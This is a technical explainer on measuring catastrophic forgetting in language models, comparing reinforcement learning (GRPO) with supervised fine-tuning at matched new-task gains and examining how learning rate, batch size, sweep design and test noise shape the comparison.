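# Matching task gains and compute when comparing forgetting under reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

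## The two training methods and how forgetting is measured

Catastrophic forgetting occurs when training a neural network on something new makes it lose abilities it already had. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the problem in 1989 in the small networks of the time, and it still occurs in large language models. A developer who trains a general-purpose model on chemistry questions may find that it answers them better but writes worse code, or complies with harmful requests it used to decline.

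Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a narrower task. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers, and a reward determines which become more likely. Since 2025, several research groups have reported that RL causes less forgetting than SFT. How far this holds depends a good deal on how the two methods are compared.

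### What each method trains on

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each position, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to answer $y$ after prompt $x$ is usually written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. The model is often called a "policy", a term from RL.

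SFT needs a finished answer $y^*$ for every prompt. It minimises the negative log-likelihood of that answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y^*|} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

A token that the model already gives probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to this sum, while a token at 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training therefore mostly pushes the model toward the parts of the answer that it would have been unlikely to write on its own.

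RL needs only prompts and a way of scoring answers. In most of the studies at issue here the score is a verifiable reward: a program checks the answer and returns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, for instance, checked the final answers to maths problems against known solutions and proposed running generated code against test cases. The model samples an answer, the program scores it, and training minimises

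$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[A(x,y)\,\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here $A$ is the advantage, which measures how much better the answer scored than a baseline for the same prompt. Each update treats the sampled answers as fixed and changes only their log-probabilities, raising them where the advantage is positive and lowering them where it is negative. Methods that work this way are called policy-gradient methods.

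The member of the family that most of these studies use is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to predict how well answers will score and takes the prediction as its baseline. GRPO does without that network. It samples a group of answers to one prompt and normalises each reward $r_i$ within the group:

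$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

An answer's advantage thus depends entirely on the other answers in its group. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO usually takes many samples per prompt for this reason. *DeepSeek-R1* uses 16 and *DeepSeekMath* uses 64. Clipping restrains the updates by removing the incentive to move an answer's probability far from its value at the time of sampling, and an optional penalty discourages drift from a reference model, which is often the starting model.

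An arithmetic prompt makes the difference concrete. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained models on Countdown, a task in which the model must combine listed numbers, using each only once, to reach a target. Take the numbers 3, 7 and 25 and the target 46. For SFT a person, or more often a stronger model, supplies an answer such as "7 times 3 is 21, and 21 plus 25 is 46, so the equation is 7 × 3 + 25". The model trains on exactly that text, including its wording and the order of its steps. For RL nobody supplies a text. The model attempts the prompt five times (the group size that Chen and colleagues used) and might produce the following:

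| Sampled answer | Value | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 + 7 + 3 | 35 | 0 | −0.5 |
| (25 − 7) × 3 | 54 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 25 × 3 − 7 | 68 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 25 + 3 × 7 | 46 | 1 | +2 |
| (7 − 3) × 25 | 100 | 0 | −0.5 |

The mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the fourth answer has an advantage of 2 and the others have −0.5. The update makes the fourth answer more likely, in the model's own wording, and the other four less likely. If all five answers had been wrong, every reward would have equalled the mean, so every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the prompt. SFT would still have pushed the model towards the supplied text.

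*DeepSeekMath* describes both updates in the same form. Each takes answers from some source and adjusts each answer's log-probability according to a weight. SFT takes its answers from a fixed dataset and gives every token a weight of 1, while GRPO takes them from the model and derives the weights from the rewards. If correct answers had an advantage of 1 and wrong ones 0, the RL loss would reduce to the SFT loss on the model's own correct answers.

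Answers sampled from the current model are on-policy data. Answers from any other source are off-policy, including those written by a person, a stronger model, or the same model before training. In practice, data can be more or less off-policy. For example, DeepSeek-AI generated 8,192 answers at a time and split them into 16 portions for successive updates, so the model had already been updated fifteen times by the time it trained on the last portion.

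### Steps, batches and distance moved

Training consists of optimiser steps, each of which updates the model's parameters once. The learning rate scales the size of each update, and the batch size is the number of examples used to compute it. An epoch is one pass through the training set.

With the number of epochs fixed, a smaller batch means more steps. Chen and colleagues had 12,000 training examples for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Two epochs took about 188 steps at their batch size of 128 and would have taken 1,500 at a batch size of 16. In RL, a "batch" may count either prompts or sampled answers, so readers may want to check which one a paper means. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the stated batch size of 512 counts answers, with 16 for each of the 32 questions in a step, and 10,400 such steps came to only 1.6 epochs.

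As the parameters change, so do the probabilities that the model gives to answers. The usual measure of how far two distributions $P$ and $Q$ lie apart is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\text{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it is not symmetric. Suppose the starting model $\pi_0$ splits evenly between two ways of writing an answer, and the trained model $\pi$ uses the first 99% of the time. Then $\text{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$ is 1.61 and $\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$ is 0.64, in natural logarithms. The forward KL, $\text{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$, averages over what the starting model would write, so it is large when the trained model has become very unlikely to produce something that used to be common. The reverse KL averages over what the trained model writes now, and is large when that includes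 outputs the starting model almost never produced. The drift penalty in GRPO uses the reverse KL.

Confusingly, the same two words also describe the training objectives themselves. Chen and colleagues measure the divergence between the trained model and a target distribution $\pi^*$ that training aims at. The SFT loss equals $\text{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$ plus a constant, which makes SFT a forward-KL method. RL with a drift penalty of weight $\beta$ amounts to minimising $\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*)$, the reverse, where

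$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The RL target is the starting model $\pi_0$ with extra weight on the answers that earn a reward. In SFT, the target is the distribution of whoever or whatever wrote the demonstrations, which need not be close to $\pi_0$. This difference is a large part of why one might expect RL to disturb a model less, but it only describes the distribution training moves toward, not how much any given run forgets.

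### Gain and drop

Measuring forgetting takes at least two kinds of test, one for the new task and one for everything else. Write $\text{Acc}_{\text{new}}$ for accuracy on the new task and $\text{Acc}_j$ for accuracy on the $j$-th of $M$ benchmarks unrelated to it. These $M$ benchmarks are the retention suite. Then, in percentage points,

$$\text{Gain} = \text{Acc}_{\text{new}}(\pi) - \text{Acc}_{\text{new}}(\pi_0)$$

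$$\text{Drop} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left[\text{Acc}_j(\pi_0) - \text{Acc}_j(\pi)\right]$$

Here is an invented model before and after training on Countdown:

| Test | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (new task) | 20% | 50% | +30 |
| General knowledge | 60% | 58% | −2 |
| Mathematics | 50% | 44% | −6 |
| Instruction following | 70% | 60% | −10 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 80% | 82% | +2 |

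Its gain is 30 points, and its drop is (2 + 6 + 10 − 2) / 4 = 4 points. The improvement in refusals offsets part of the losses elsewhere, and the average alone does not show that instruction following fell by 10 points.

Some studies measure forgetting differently. In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a model on seven tasks in sequence and compared its final accuracy on each task with the best accuracy it had reached after learning that task. If accuracy on a task was 40% before any training, rose to 90% and ended at 75%, this counts as 15 points forgotten, even though the model is still 35 points above where it started. These figures cannot be converted into drops. The study also tested the model on general benchmarks before and after the whole sequence, and the definition of drop applies directly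 to those results.

### The claim, and why two runs cannot settle it

The claim under test is that RL forgets less than SFT when both reach similar performance on the new task. Three groups made this claim at about the same time in 2025: Lai and colleagues; Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*; and Chen and colleagues, whose paper circulated that year and was published in 2026. They disagree about the cause. Lai and colleagues point to updates vanishing on prompts where all the sampled answers get the same score, while the other two groups credit on-policy data.

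*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (October 2026) still takes the claim as given and offers a theoretical explanation for it. But Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, object that existing comparisons of SFT and RL vary many factors at once, which makes it hard to isolate what on-policy data contributes. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, go further and argue that much of the forgetting reported for SFT comes from the settings researchers chose for it.

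Most of the difficulty comes from the condition "at similar new-task performance". Without it, the claim would mean almost nothing, because a model can avoid forgetting by not learning. At a learning rate of zero, gain and drop are both zero. As the learning rate rises, the gain grows, and at some point the drop grows too. Varying a method's settings therefore produces a curve of drop against gain, and a single run is one point on or near that curve.

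Suppose SFT and RL had the same curve on a task, with a drop of 1 point at a gain of 20, 3 points at a gain of 25 and 12 points at a gain of 27. If a researcher's SFT run ended at a gain of 27 and their RL run at 25, they would report nearly equal gains and four times as much forgetting under SFT. The numbers would be correct, but the difference would come entirely from where the runs ended on the curve. If the SFT run had ended at 20 instead, SFT would appear to cause less forgetting than RL.

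Some studies run the two methods at different settings. Lai and colleagues trained SFT at a learning rate of 0.00001 with batches of 24, and their RL methods at 0.000001 with batches of 512. This can be reasonable, since the best settings for one method may work badly for the other, but it leaves unclear where each method was on its curve. Results also vary with the random seed. When Joshi and colleagues repeated a GRPO run on MMLU with three seeds, accuracy on the new task had a standard deviation of 3.9 points.

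Shenfeld and colleagues recognised the problem and trained dozens of models per method in order to compare whole curves. Even then, someone has to decide which runs go into the curve and what the axes measure. The choices that can tilt a comparison are these:

- The level of gain at which to compare the methods. Close to a method's maximum, the last point or two of gain can cost a great deal of forgetting.
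- The learning rates and batch sizes to try, since a curve can only contain the runs that somebody trained.
- The rule for picking the run to report. Picking by new-task accuracy alone ignores the drop altogether.
- The compute each method may use. RL has to generate its training answers and SFT does not, so an equal number of steps can hide very unequal amounts of work.
- The source of the training answers. Setting RL against SFT on a stronger model's answers changes the loss and the data together.
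- The benchmarks in the retention suite, including whether any of them test safety behaviour.

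## Comparing the methods at equal new-task gain

The simplest way to compare the methods is to run one recipe for each and compare the results. Chen and colleagues did this with four instruction-tuned models of 1 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Qwen 2.5 7B). They trained each model on one of three new tasks: MMLU, Countdown or IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. They measured forgetting as the average drop over five benchmarks: the two tasks left out of training, the maths benchmark MATH, and the safety tests WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest.

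The standard run lasted two epochs. SFT used answers that a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, had written, after the researchers had filtered out the wrong ones. RL used GRPO with a drift penalty of weight 0.05. For the two larger models the results, in percentage points, were as follows (a negative drop means that the average rose):

| Model | New task | SFT gain | SFT drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
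| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

SFT forgot more in every row, usually by a wide margin. But the gains also differ, and neither method always gained more. On IFEval, SFT gained about 7 points more than GRPO with either model, so some of its extra forgetting may come from learning more. On Countdown with Llama, GRPO gained 60.4 points and SFT only 25.5.

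A mismatch like the one on Countdown does little harm to the case for RL, because GRPO gained more than SFT and lost less. Stopping GRPO early, at SFT's gain, would presumably not have made it forget more. But such a comparison doesn't show how well SFT could have done, since a run that loses 36 points while gaining 25 may simply be a bad SFT run. One reason to suspect this is that, as Joshi and colleagues note, the demonstrations Chen and colleagues released for Countdown contain no reasoning traces. A model trained on them learns to state an equation without working towards it, which could explain much of the 35-point gap in gain.

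The IFEval rows are harder to interpret because SFT both gained more and dropped more. The gains are close only for Qwen on MMLU, at 9.4 and 8.4, where SFT dropped 14.6 points and GRPO dropped 0.2. That row is the best evidence in the table for the claim as usually stated, at least for the settings used.

### Why drop per point of gain is not a fair correction

Dividing the points lost by the points gained may not correct for the methods' unequal gains on the new task. On IFEval with Llama, SFT lost 1.10 points for every point it gained and GRPO lost 0.18, so SFT appears to forget about six times as much for the same gain.

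The division is fair only if drop grows in proportion to gain. Write $D(g)$ for the drop that a method incurs at gain $g$. If $D(g) = cg$, then the ratio is $c$ wherever the run happens to end, and $c$ describes the method. Otherwise the ratio changes along the curve:

$$\frac{d}{dg}\left[\frac{D(g)}{g}\right] = \frac{1}{g}\left(D'(g) - \frac{D(g)}{g}\right)$$

The drop per point of gain rises whenever the next point of gain adds a larger drop than the earlier points did on average, as happens on a curve that starts flat and then steepens. On the invented curve from the previous section, the drops of 1, 3 and 12 points at gains of 20, 25 and 27 give ratios of 0.05, 0.12 and 0.44. Two methods that shared this curve could therefore differ almost ninefold in drop per point of gain if they were measured at different gains.

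The error can be large. If SFT's drop on IFEval shrank in proportion to its gain, SFT would lose about 20 points at GRPO's gain of 18.4. When Joshi and colleagues reran this case with a lower learning rate and a smaller batch, SFT gained 18.2 points and lost 1.6.

The ratio can also mislead when drops are close to zero. Chen and colleagues ran an older RL algorithm, REINFORCE, without GRPO's advantage estimate. On Countdown with Llama, REINFORCE gained 7.5 points with a drop of −0.8, while GRPO gained 60.4 points with a drop of −0.5. Dividing drop by gain gives −0.11 for REINFORCE and −0.01 for GRPO, so REINFORCE gets the better ratio even though GRPO gained eight times as much and the two drops are nearly the same.

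### Stopping at a target

A more direct approach is to fix a level of gain, train with each method until the model reaches it, and compare the drops. Chen and colleagues did this in a simulation where the "model" is a probability distribution over single numbers. The target distribution has two humps, one for prior knowledge and one for the new task. Gain is the increase in the model's overlap with the new-task hump, and drop is the decrease in its overlap with the prior-knowledge hump, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Training stopped once the gain reached 0.9, or after 1,000 steps. Forward KL stood in for SFT and reverse KL for RL.

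When the model had two humps, it lost 0.12 of its overlap with the old hump under forward KL and very little under reverse KL. When it had only one hump, it lost more under reverse KL (0.70) than under forward KL (0.64). Chen and colleagues argue that real language models are closer to the two-hump case.

The new-task gains here match exactly, but the result still depends on settings. In the two-hump case, the researchers tried forward KL at learning rates of 0.15 and 0.01. At 0.01, the rate they used for reverse KL, forward KL failed to learn the new hump. The 0.12 figure therefore comes from a run with a learning rate fifteen times the one used for reverse KL, and they tried no rates in between.

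Stopping at a target is also awkward with a real language model. Many recipes gradually lower the learning rate to almost nothing by the planned end of training. A run stopped midway misses the low-rate phase, so it may differ from a run planned to end at that point. Accuracy also fluctuates between checkpoints, so the first checkpoint to cross the target will often have scored high by chance.

### The frontier protocol

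Shenfeld and colleagues compared whole curves instead of picking a single target. On their project page, they describe RL as forgetting less "even at matched new-task accuracy". The abstracts of the 2025 preprint and the 2026 ICLR version both use the looser phrase "despite similar performance at a new task".

They began with a sweep. For the language experiments they trained Qwen 2.5 3B on three new tasks: maths problems, science questions (from chemistry) and tool use, in which the model has to produce the right call to a software tool. The settings they tried were these:

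| Setting | SFT | RL (GRPO) |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.00001, 0.00003, 0.00005, 0.00007, 0.00009 | 0.00001, 0.00002, 0.00003, 0.00004, 0.00005 |
| Learning-rate schedule | constant or cosine decay | constant |
| Epochs | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| Batch | 16, 32, 64 or 128 examples | 8 prompts with 64 answers each |
| Passes over each batch of sampled answers | not applicable | 1 or 2 |
| Possible combinations | 80 | 10 |

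The RL runs had no drift penalty.

The researchers then scored every trained model on new-task performance and retention. For maths and science, they checked only the final answer, not the reasoning before it. For tool use, they extracted the model's calls and matched them against the correct ones. They measured retention on a set of unrelated benchmarks using a standard software package, the Language Model Evaluation Harness.

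Then they filtered the runs. A run lies on its method's Pareto frontier if no other run of that method matches or beats its gain with a smaller drop. Shenfeld and colleagues kept the runs within 2 accuracy points of the frontier and discarded the rest. Six invented runs show how this works:

| Run | Gain | Drop | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.5 | on the frontier |
| B | 18 | 1 | on the frontier |
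| C | 22 | 3 | on the frontier |
| D | 25 | 9 | on the frontier |
| E | 17 | 2.5 | kept, since B is better on both axes but only slightly |
| F | 19 | 6 | discarded, since C gains 3 points more and loses 3 fewer |

Finally, they fitted an exponential function to each method's remaining runs. The two smooth curves show each method's drop at any given new-task gain.

On all three language tasks, RL kept more of the model's earlier abilities than SFT at the same new-task accuracy. Shenfeld and colleagues also traced SFT frontiers on the science task for Qwen models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The larger models started with better general abilities, but at every size SFT reached high accuracy on the science questions only with substantial losses in those abilities.

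A further comparison used an RL model and an SFT model with similar final accuracy on the new task. Both were given random Wikipedia paragraphs, to check whether paragraphs that the starting model represented as similar were still represented as similar after training. On a scale where 1 means unchanged, the RL model scored 0.94 and the SFT model 0.56. This supports the frontiers with a different kind of evidence, because a model that only answers in the wrong format would lose marks on a benchmark but not on this test. The comparison still covers selected runs, and other SFT runs with the same accuracy might have scored differently.

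The robot experiment followed the same protocol with OpenVLA-7B, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. The new task was to grasp and lift a can in a simulator. The retention suite was a single task, opening and closing a drawer. For SFT, the researchers placed the can at each point of a 10-by-10 grid and collected ten successful demonstrations per point from another robot model, RT-1. They swept seven learning rates, from 0.000001 to 0.00003, and three batch sizes. For RL, they used REINFORCE, with five attempts per grid point at each iteration and a reward for success. RL again caused less forgetting, so the pattern extends beyond text, though one drawer task is a narrow measure of forgetting in a robot model.

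### What the frontier depends on

These curves are much better evidence than a single run per method, but they still depend on which runs the researchers trained and how they connected the results.

If the grid omits the gentlest SFT runs, the SFT curve will overstate forgetting, and the plot won't reveal the error. In Shenfeld and colleagues' language sweep, SFT's lowest learning rate was 0.00001. The rerun by Joshi and colleagues that kept SFT's drop on IFEval to 1.6 points used half that, though with a different model. But their gentle SFT run on tool use combined a learning rate of 0.00001 with a batch size of 16, and Shenfeld and colleagues' grid includes that combination. The grid therefore covered at least one setting where SFT tends to do well, so a careless choice of grid is not an obvious explanation for the gap.

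Some later sweeps have been narrower. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, introduced self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), an on-policy method that learns from demonstrations. A copy of the model is given the demonstration and corrects the answers that the model writes without it. They compared SDFT with SFT using three learning rates for each method, which leaves large gaps in a curve that can become steep between neighboring rates.

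The number of runs also matters, because each extra run is another chance to land on the frontier, which gives the method with the larger sweep an advantage. Shenfeld and colleagues' grid favours SFT, with 80 combinations to RL's 10, and RL still came out ahead, which makes their result more convincing. The eight-to-one ratio overstates SFT's advantage, since both methods had five learning rates and many of the SFT runs differ only in schedule, batch size or number of epochs. Joshi and colleagues point out that their sweep favours SDFT, which had 42 candidate runs to SFT's 21 because it has an extra setting with two values.

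A larger sweep produces better results partly through luck. Suppose that every run of a method had the same true accuracy, and that measured scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of 10 runs would score about 3 points too high on average, and the best of 80 nearly 5 points too high. Both frontiers therefore make their methods look better than they are, and the frontier from the larger sweep does so by more. The same happens on the retention axis, where the luckiest runs appear to have forgotten least.

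The usual remedy is to choose runs on one set of questions and report their results on another. Joshi and colleagues did this on their science task, with 100 questions for choosing and 407 for reporting. Keeping runs near the frontier, as Shenfeld and colleagues did, and fitting a curve through them also reduces the effect of luck in any single run. But the curve is then fitted partly to runs that are slightly worse than the best, so it depends on how many such runs there are.

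Fitting a curve also adds assumptions. None of the invented runs above has a gain between 22 and 25. At a gain of 24, an exponential through runs C and D gives a drop of about 6 points, and a straight line between them gives 7. Someone who needs a gain of at least 24 and must choose among these six models has to take run D and accept a drop of 9 points. An exponential also bends gradually, so it will smooth out a curve that stays flat and then drops suddenly. If the two methods have runs at different gains, part of the gap between their curves at a given gain may come from the fit. Plotting the individual runs along with the curve, and comparing the methods only where both have runs, reduces this risk.

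A frontier, even if estimated perfectly, shows a method's best results rather than its typical ones. Suppose 3 of 80 SFT runs came close to the SFT frontier and the other 77 forgot badly, while 9 of 10 RL runs came close to the RL frontier. The two frontiers could coincide, but a developer who could do only one run would still be right to prefer RL. The frontier is the right evidence for whether SFT inherently causes forgetting, but the spread of all the runs is more informative for predicting what an ordinary recipe will do. A paper that reports both lets readers answer either question.

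### How closely gains can be matched

All of this assumes that one can tell when two gains are equal. Both methods begin from the same model, so its starting accuracy cancels, and comparing gains comes down to comparing final accuracies. These are estimates from a limited number of questions. For accuracy $\hat{p}$ on $N$ independent questions, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}\,(1-\hat{p})}{N}}$$

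The tool-use test that Joshi and colleagues took from the SDFT study has 97 questions, so each question is worth 1.03 percentage points. At an accuracy of 67%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.67 \times 0.33 / 97}$, or about 4.8 points.

A rough 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, here about 9 points either way. This relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages over many items follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated benchmarks with known accuracy. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson score interval, which is more reliable on small tests. For 65 right answers out of 97, the Wilson interval is about 57% to 76%.

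Joshi and colleagues report a pair of SFT runs on this test that shows what is at stake. Each figure is a mean over three seeds, with the standard deviation between seeds:

| SFT settings | Tool-use accuracy | Retention average |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.00005, batch size 64 | 67.35 ± 0.59 | 54.26 ± 0.66 |
| Learning rate 0.00001, batch size 16 | 66.32 ± 1.19 | 63.54 ± 0.17 |

The accuracies differ by 1.03 points, or one question. Because scores come in whole questions, the means and standard deviations determine the individual results. The more aggressive setting got 65, 65 and 66 questions right, and the gentler one got 63, 65 and 65. These results are too close to show which setting is better at tool use. The retention averages, however, differ by more than 9 points, many times their variation between seeds.

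Picking the run with the highest tool-use accuracy would have meant answering one more question correctly but losing 9 more points of general ability than with the other run. If that run had represented SFT in a comparison "at equal gain" with an RL run, the reported drop would have been 10.7 points instead of 1.4.

Noise in the measured gain matters most where the curve is steep, because a small error $\delta$ in the gain changes the drop read off the curve by about $D'(g)\,\delta$. Between the two SFT runs above, the drop changes by about 9 points for each point of gain, so an error of a single question is enough to decide the outcome of the comparison.

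Testing both models on the same questions helps. If they had answered separate sets of 97, the standard error of the difference between them would be about 6.8 points. With shared questions one can pair the answers, and then any question that both models get right, or both get wrong, contributes nothing to the difference. Suppose $b$ questions go only to the first model and $c$ only to the second. The difference in accuracy is $(b - c)/N$, and its standard error is approximately

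$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} \approx \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{(b + c) - \frac{(b-c)^2}{N}}$$

If the two models disagree on 11 of the 97 questions, with one model right on 6 of them and the other right on 5, the standard error of the difference in their scores is 3.4 points. Pairing halves the uncertainty in this example, but a one-question gap is still too small to distinguish from chance. At the same rate of disagreement, estimating the difference to within 1 point either way would take about 4,400 questions with pairing and about 17,000 without it. Pairing requires the answers to individual questions, so readers can't use it when a paper publishes only averages.

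Repeating a run with new seeds averages out the randomness of training, but the questions stay the same, so it cannot show whether another 97 questions would have favoured the other model. Whether training or the choice of questions adds more noise varies from study to study. On the tool-use test, seeds moved the scores by about a point, far less than the 4.8 points that come from having so few questions. For GRPO on MMLU, training adds more noise. With 2,042 test questions, the standard error from the questions is about 1 point, while the scores from the three seeds that Joshi and colleagues ran had a standard deviation of 3.9 points. Averaging three such runs still leaves a standard error of about 2.3 points, so adding seeds would help much more here than adding questions.

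The table of results from Chen and colleagues gives one figure per cell and no measure of spread. The test sets have 1,000 to 2,042 questions, so the gaps in gain of around 7 points on IFEval are too large to be explained by the choice of questions. The 1-point gap on MMLU with Qwen is well within the noise, so it is reasonable to treat that pair as matched. But if GRPO varies as much between seeds there as it did with Llama in Joshi and colleagues' reruns, the true gains could still differ by several points.

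The makeup of a test matters as well as its size. Of the 97 tool-use questions, 68 come from the original evaluation set of ToolAlpaca, the benchmark behind the task. Joshi and colleagues report that the other 29 are much easier to improve on through fine-tuning. Many of the 32 original questions missing from the set need several dependent steps. Two models with equal gains on this set could therefore differ on the harder questions it leaves out.

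"Equal gain" therefore has to mean equal within a stated margin, and the margin should come from the precision of the test. The lack of a significant difference is not enough, because in an unpaired comparison on 97 questions, two models could be 10 points apart without the difference being significant. A workable check is to shift one method's curve along the gain axis by the margin and see whether the gap in drop remains. In most of Chen and colleagues' results, GRPO's drop is close to zero even at high gains, so an RL curve may well be nearly flat, and shifting it would make little difference. The result then depends on whether the comparison falls on a flat or steep part of SFT's curve, which researchers can't determine from a single SFT run.

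## How learning rate and batch size change the result

Where an SFT run falls on its curve depends largely on the learning rate. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, trained three small models on MedCalc, a set of about 10,000 medical calculations with worked solutions. They ran SFT at two learning rates and then tested general abilities such as instruction following, maths and coding. The accuracies, in per cent, were as follows:

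| Model | MedCalc, rate 0.000001 | MedCalc, rate 0.000005 | General, rate 0.000001 | General, rate 0.000005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 49.5 | 54.6 | 62.0 | 33.4 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 54.8 | 57.8 | 78.4 | 54.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.9 | 55.1 | 67.3 | 26.6 |
| Average | 53.4 | 55.8 | 69.2 | 38.1 |

On average, the fivefold increase in learning rate raised MedCalc scores by 2.4 points and lowered general ability by 31 points. Gemma lost 41 points of general ability and also did slightly worse on MedCalc, but Qwen 2.5 3B gained 5 points on MedCalc. Lin and colleagues also saw cases where even the lower rate reduced general ability.

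### Why larger steps forget more

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, found that models fine-tuned at higher learning rates lost more general ability than models trained to the same loss at lower rates. A closer fit to the new data therefore does not fully explain why higher rates cause more forgetting. They fine-tuned four pretrained 1-billion-parameter models (OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3) on conversations with an AI assistant, using a range of constant learning rates, and tested each model on six general tasks during training.

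Rofin and colleagues also measured how much the models changed internally. Each layer of a language model turns text into vectors, which vary mostly along certain directions. They calculated the average angle between these main directions before and after fine-tuning, where an angle of zero means the directions stayed the same. Higher learning rates produced larger angles, again at equal training loss, and most of the difference between rates appeared early in training.

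To see why, they evaluated OLMo 1 at points partway along each of its first 100 updates. The angle grew roughly in proportion to the distance along the update, while the loss fell by less and less. A longer step therefore disturbs the model more for the same reduction in loss.

A simple approximation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a step of length $\alpha$ lowers the loss by

$$\ell(0) - \ell(\alpha) = g\alpha - \tfrac{1}{2}h\alpha^2$$

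where $g$ is the initial slope and $h$ is the curvature, and suppose that the step disturbs the model by $c\alpha$. The disturbance per unit of loss reduction is then

$$\frac{c\,\alpha}{g\alpha - \frac{1}{2}h\alpha^2} = \frac{c}{g - \frac{1}{2}h\alpha}$$

For very short steps, this ratio is $c/g$. It doubles to $2c/g$ at $\alpha = g/h$, the step that lowers the loss the most. As $\alpha$ approaches $2g/h$, the loss hardly falls and the ratio grows without limit. Two runs can therefore reach the same loss but disturb the model by very different amounts.

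The curvature $h$ depends on the starting model. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, and Rofin and colleagues found that this leaves the model in a more sharply curved region, where the same fine-tuning rate causes more forgetting. In SmolLM3 3B, forgetting jumped at the point in pretraining where the developers began to lower the rate. Copying learning rates between studies is therefore risky, because a rate that causes little forgetting in one model can cause much more in another.

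These experiments compare models at equal training loss, but two models that fit the training examples equally well may perform differently on new questions. Rofin and colleagues left test performance on the new task out of their study, so their results explain a mechanism but don't show how much a model forgets at a given gain on that task.

Lin and colleagues approached the question through theory. They fix an improvement $\Delta$ in how well the model predicts the new data, and ask how much worse it can become at predicting text that it already handled well. Under their assumptions, the loss on the old text rises by at most

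$$k_1 \Delta + k_2 \Delta^2 \lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of each update to the model's output distribution, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the model and data. Smaller updates lower this limit. But it is only an upper limit, so it can't prove that a particular run with small updates will forget less than one with large updates. The term $k_1\Delta$ doesn't contain $\lambda$ at all, which leaves room for some forgetting however small the updates are.

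Their analysis also shows that the largest update that keeps forgetting within a given tolerance is proportional to $1/\sqrt{s}$, where $s$ is the number of tokens per training answer to which the model assigns low probability. Four times as many such tokens would therefore halve the largest update. This fits their results on ESCI, a dataset of 49,000 shopping searches in which the model must judge how well a product matches a query. The learning rate of 0.000001 gave the better trade-off when the training answers contained written reasoning, but 0.000005 did about as well when they contained only the label.

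Improbable tokens dominate SFT's updates because the gradient of the loss with respect to the correct token's score is $p - 1$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. *Clipping Low-Probability Tokens in SFT Yields a Generalizable Initialization for RL* describes a method that limits the updates from these tokens and reduced forgetting by 11.5% compared with standard SFT.

### Batch size when the number of epochs is fixed

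Because smaller batches give more steps in the same number of epochs, a lower learning rate need not mean less learning.

Most of these studies use AdamW, an optimiser that divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its usual size, so each step moves a parameter by at most roughly the learning rate. Multiplying the learning rate by the number of steps therefore gives an approximate limit on how far a parameter can move during training. A run with a learning rate of 0.00001 and a batch size of 16 takes eight times as many steps as one with a rate of 0.00005 and a batch size of 128. Each step is a fifth as large, so the limit is 1.6 times as high. Lowering the rate but keeping the batch size at 128 would cut the limit to a fifth.

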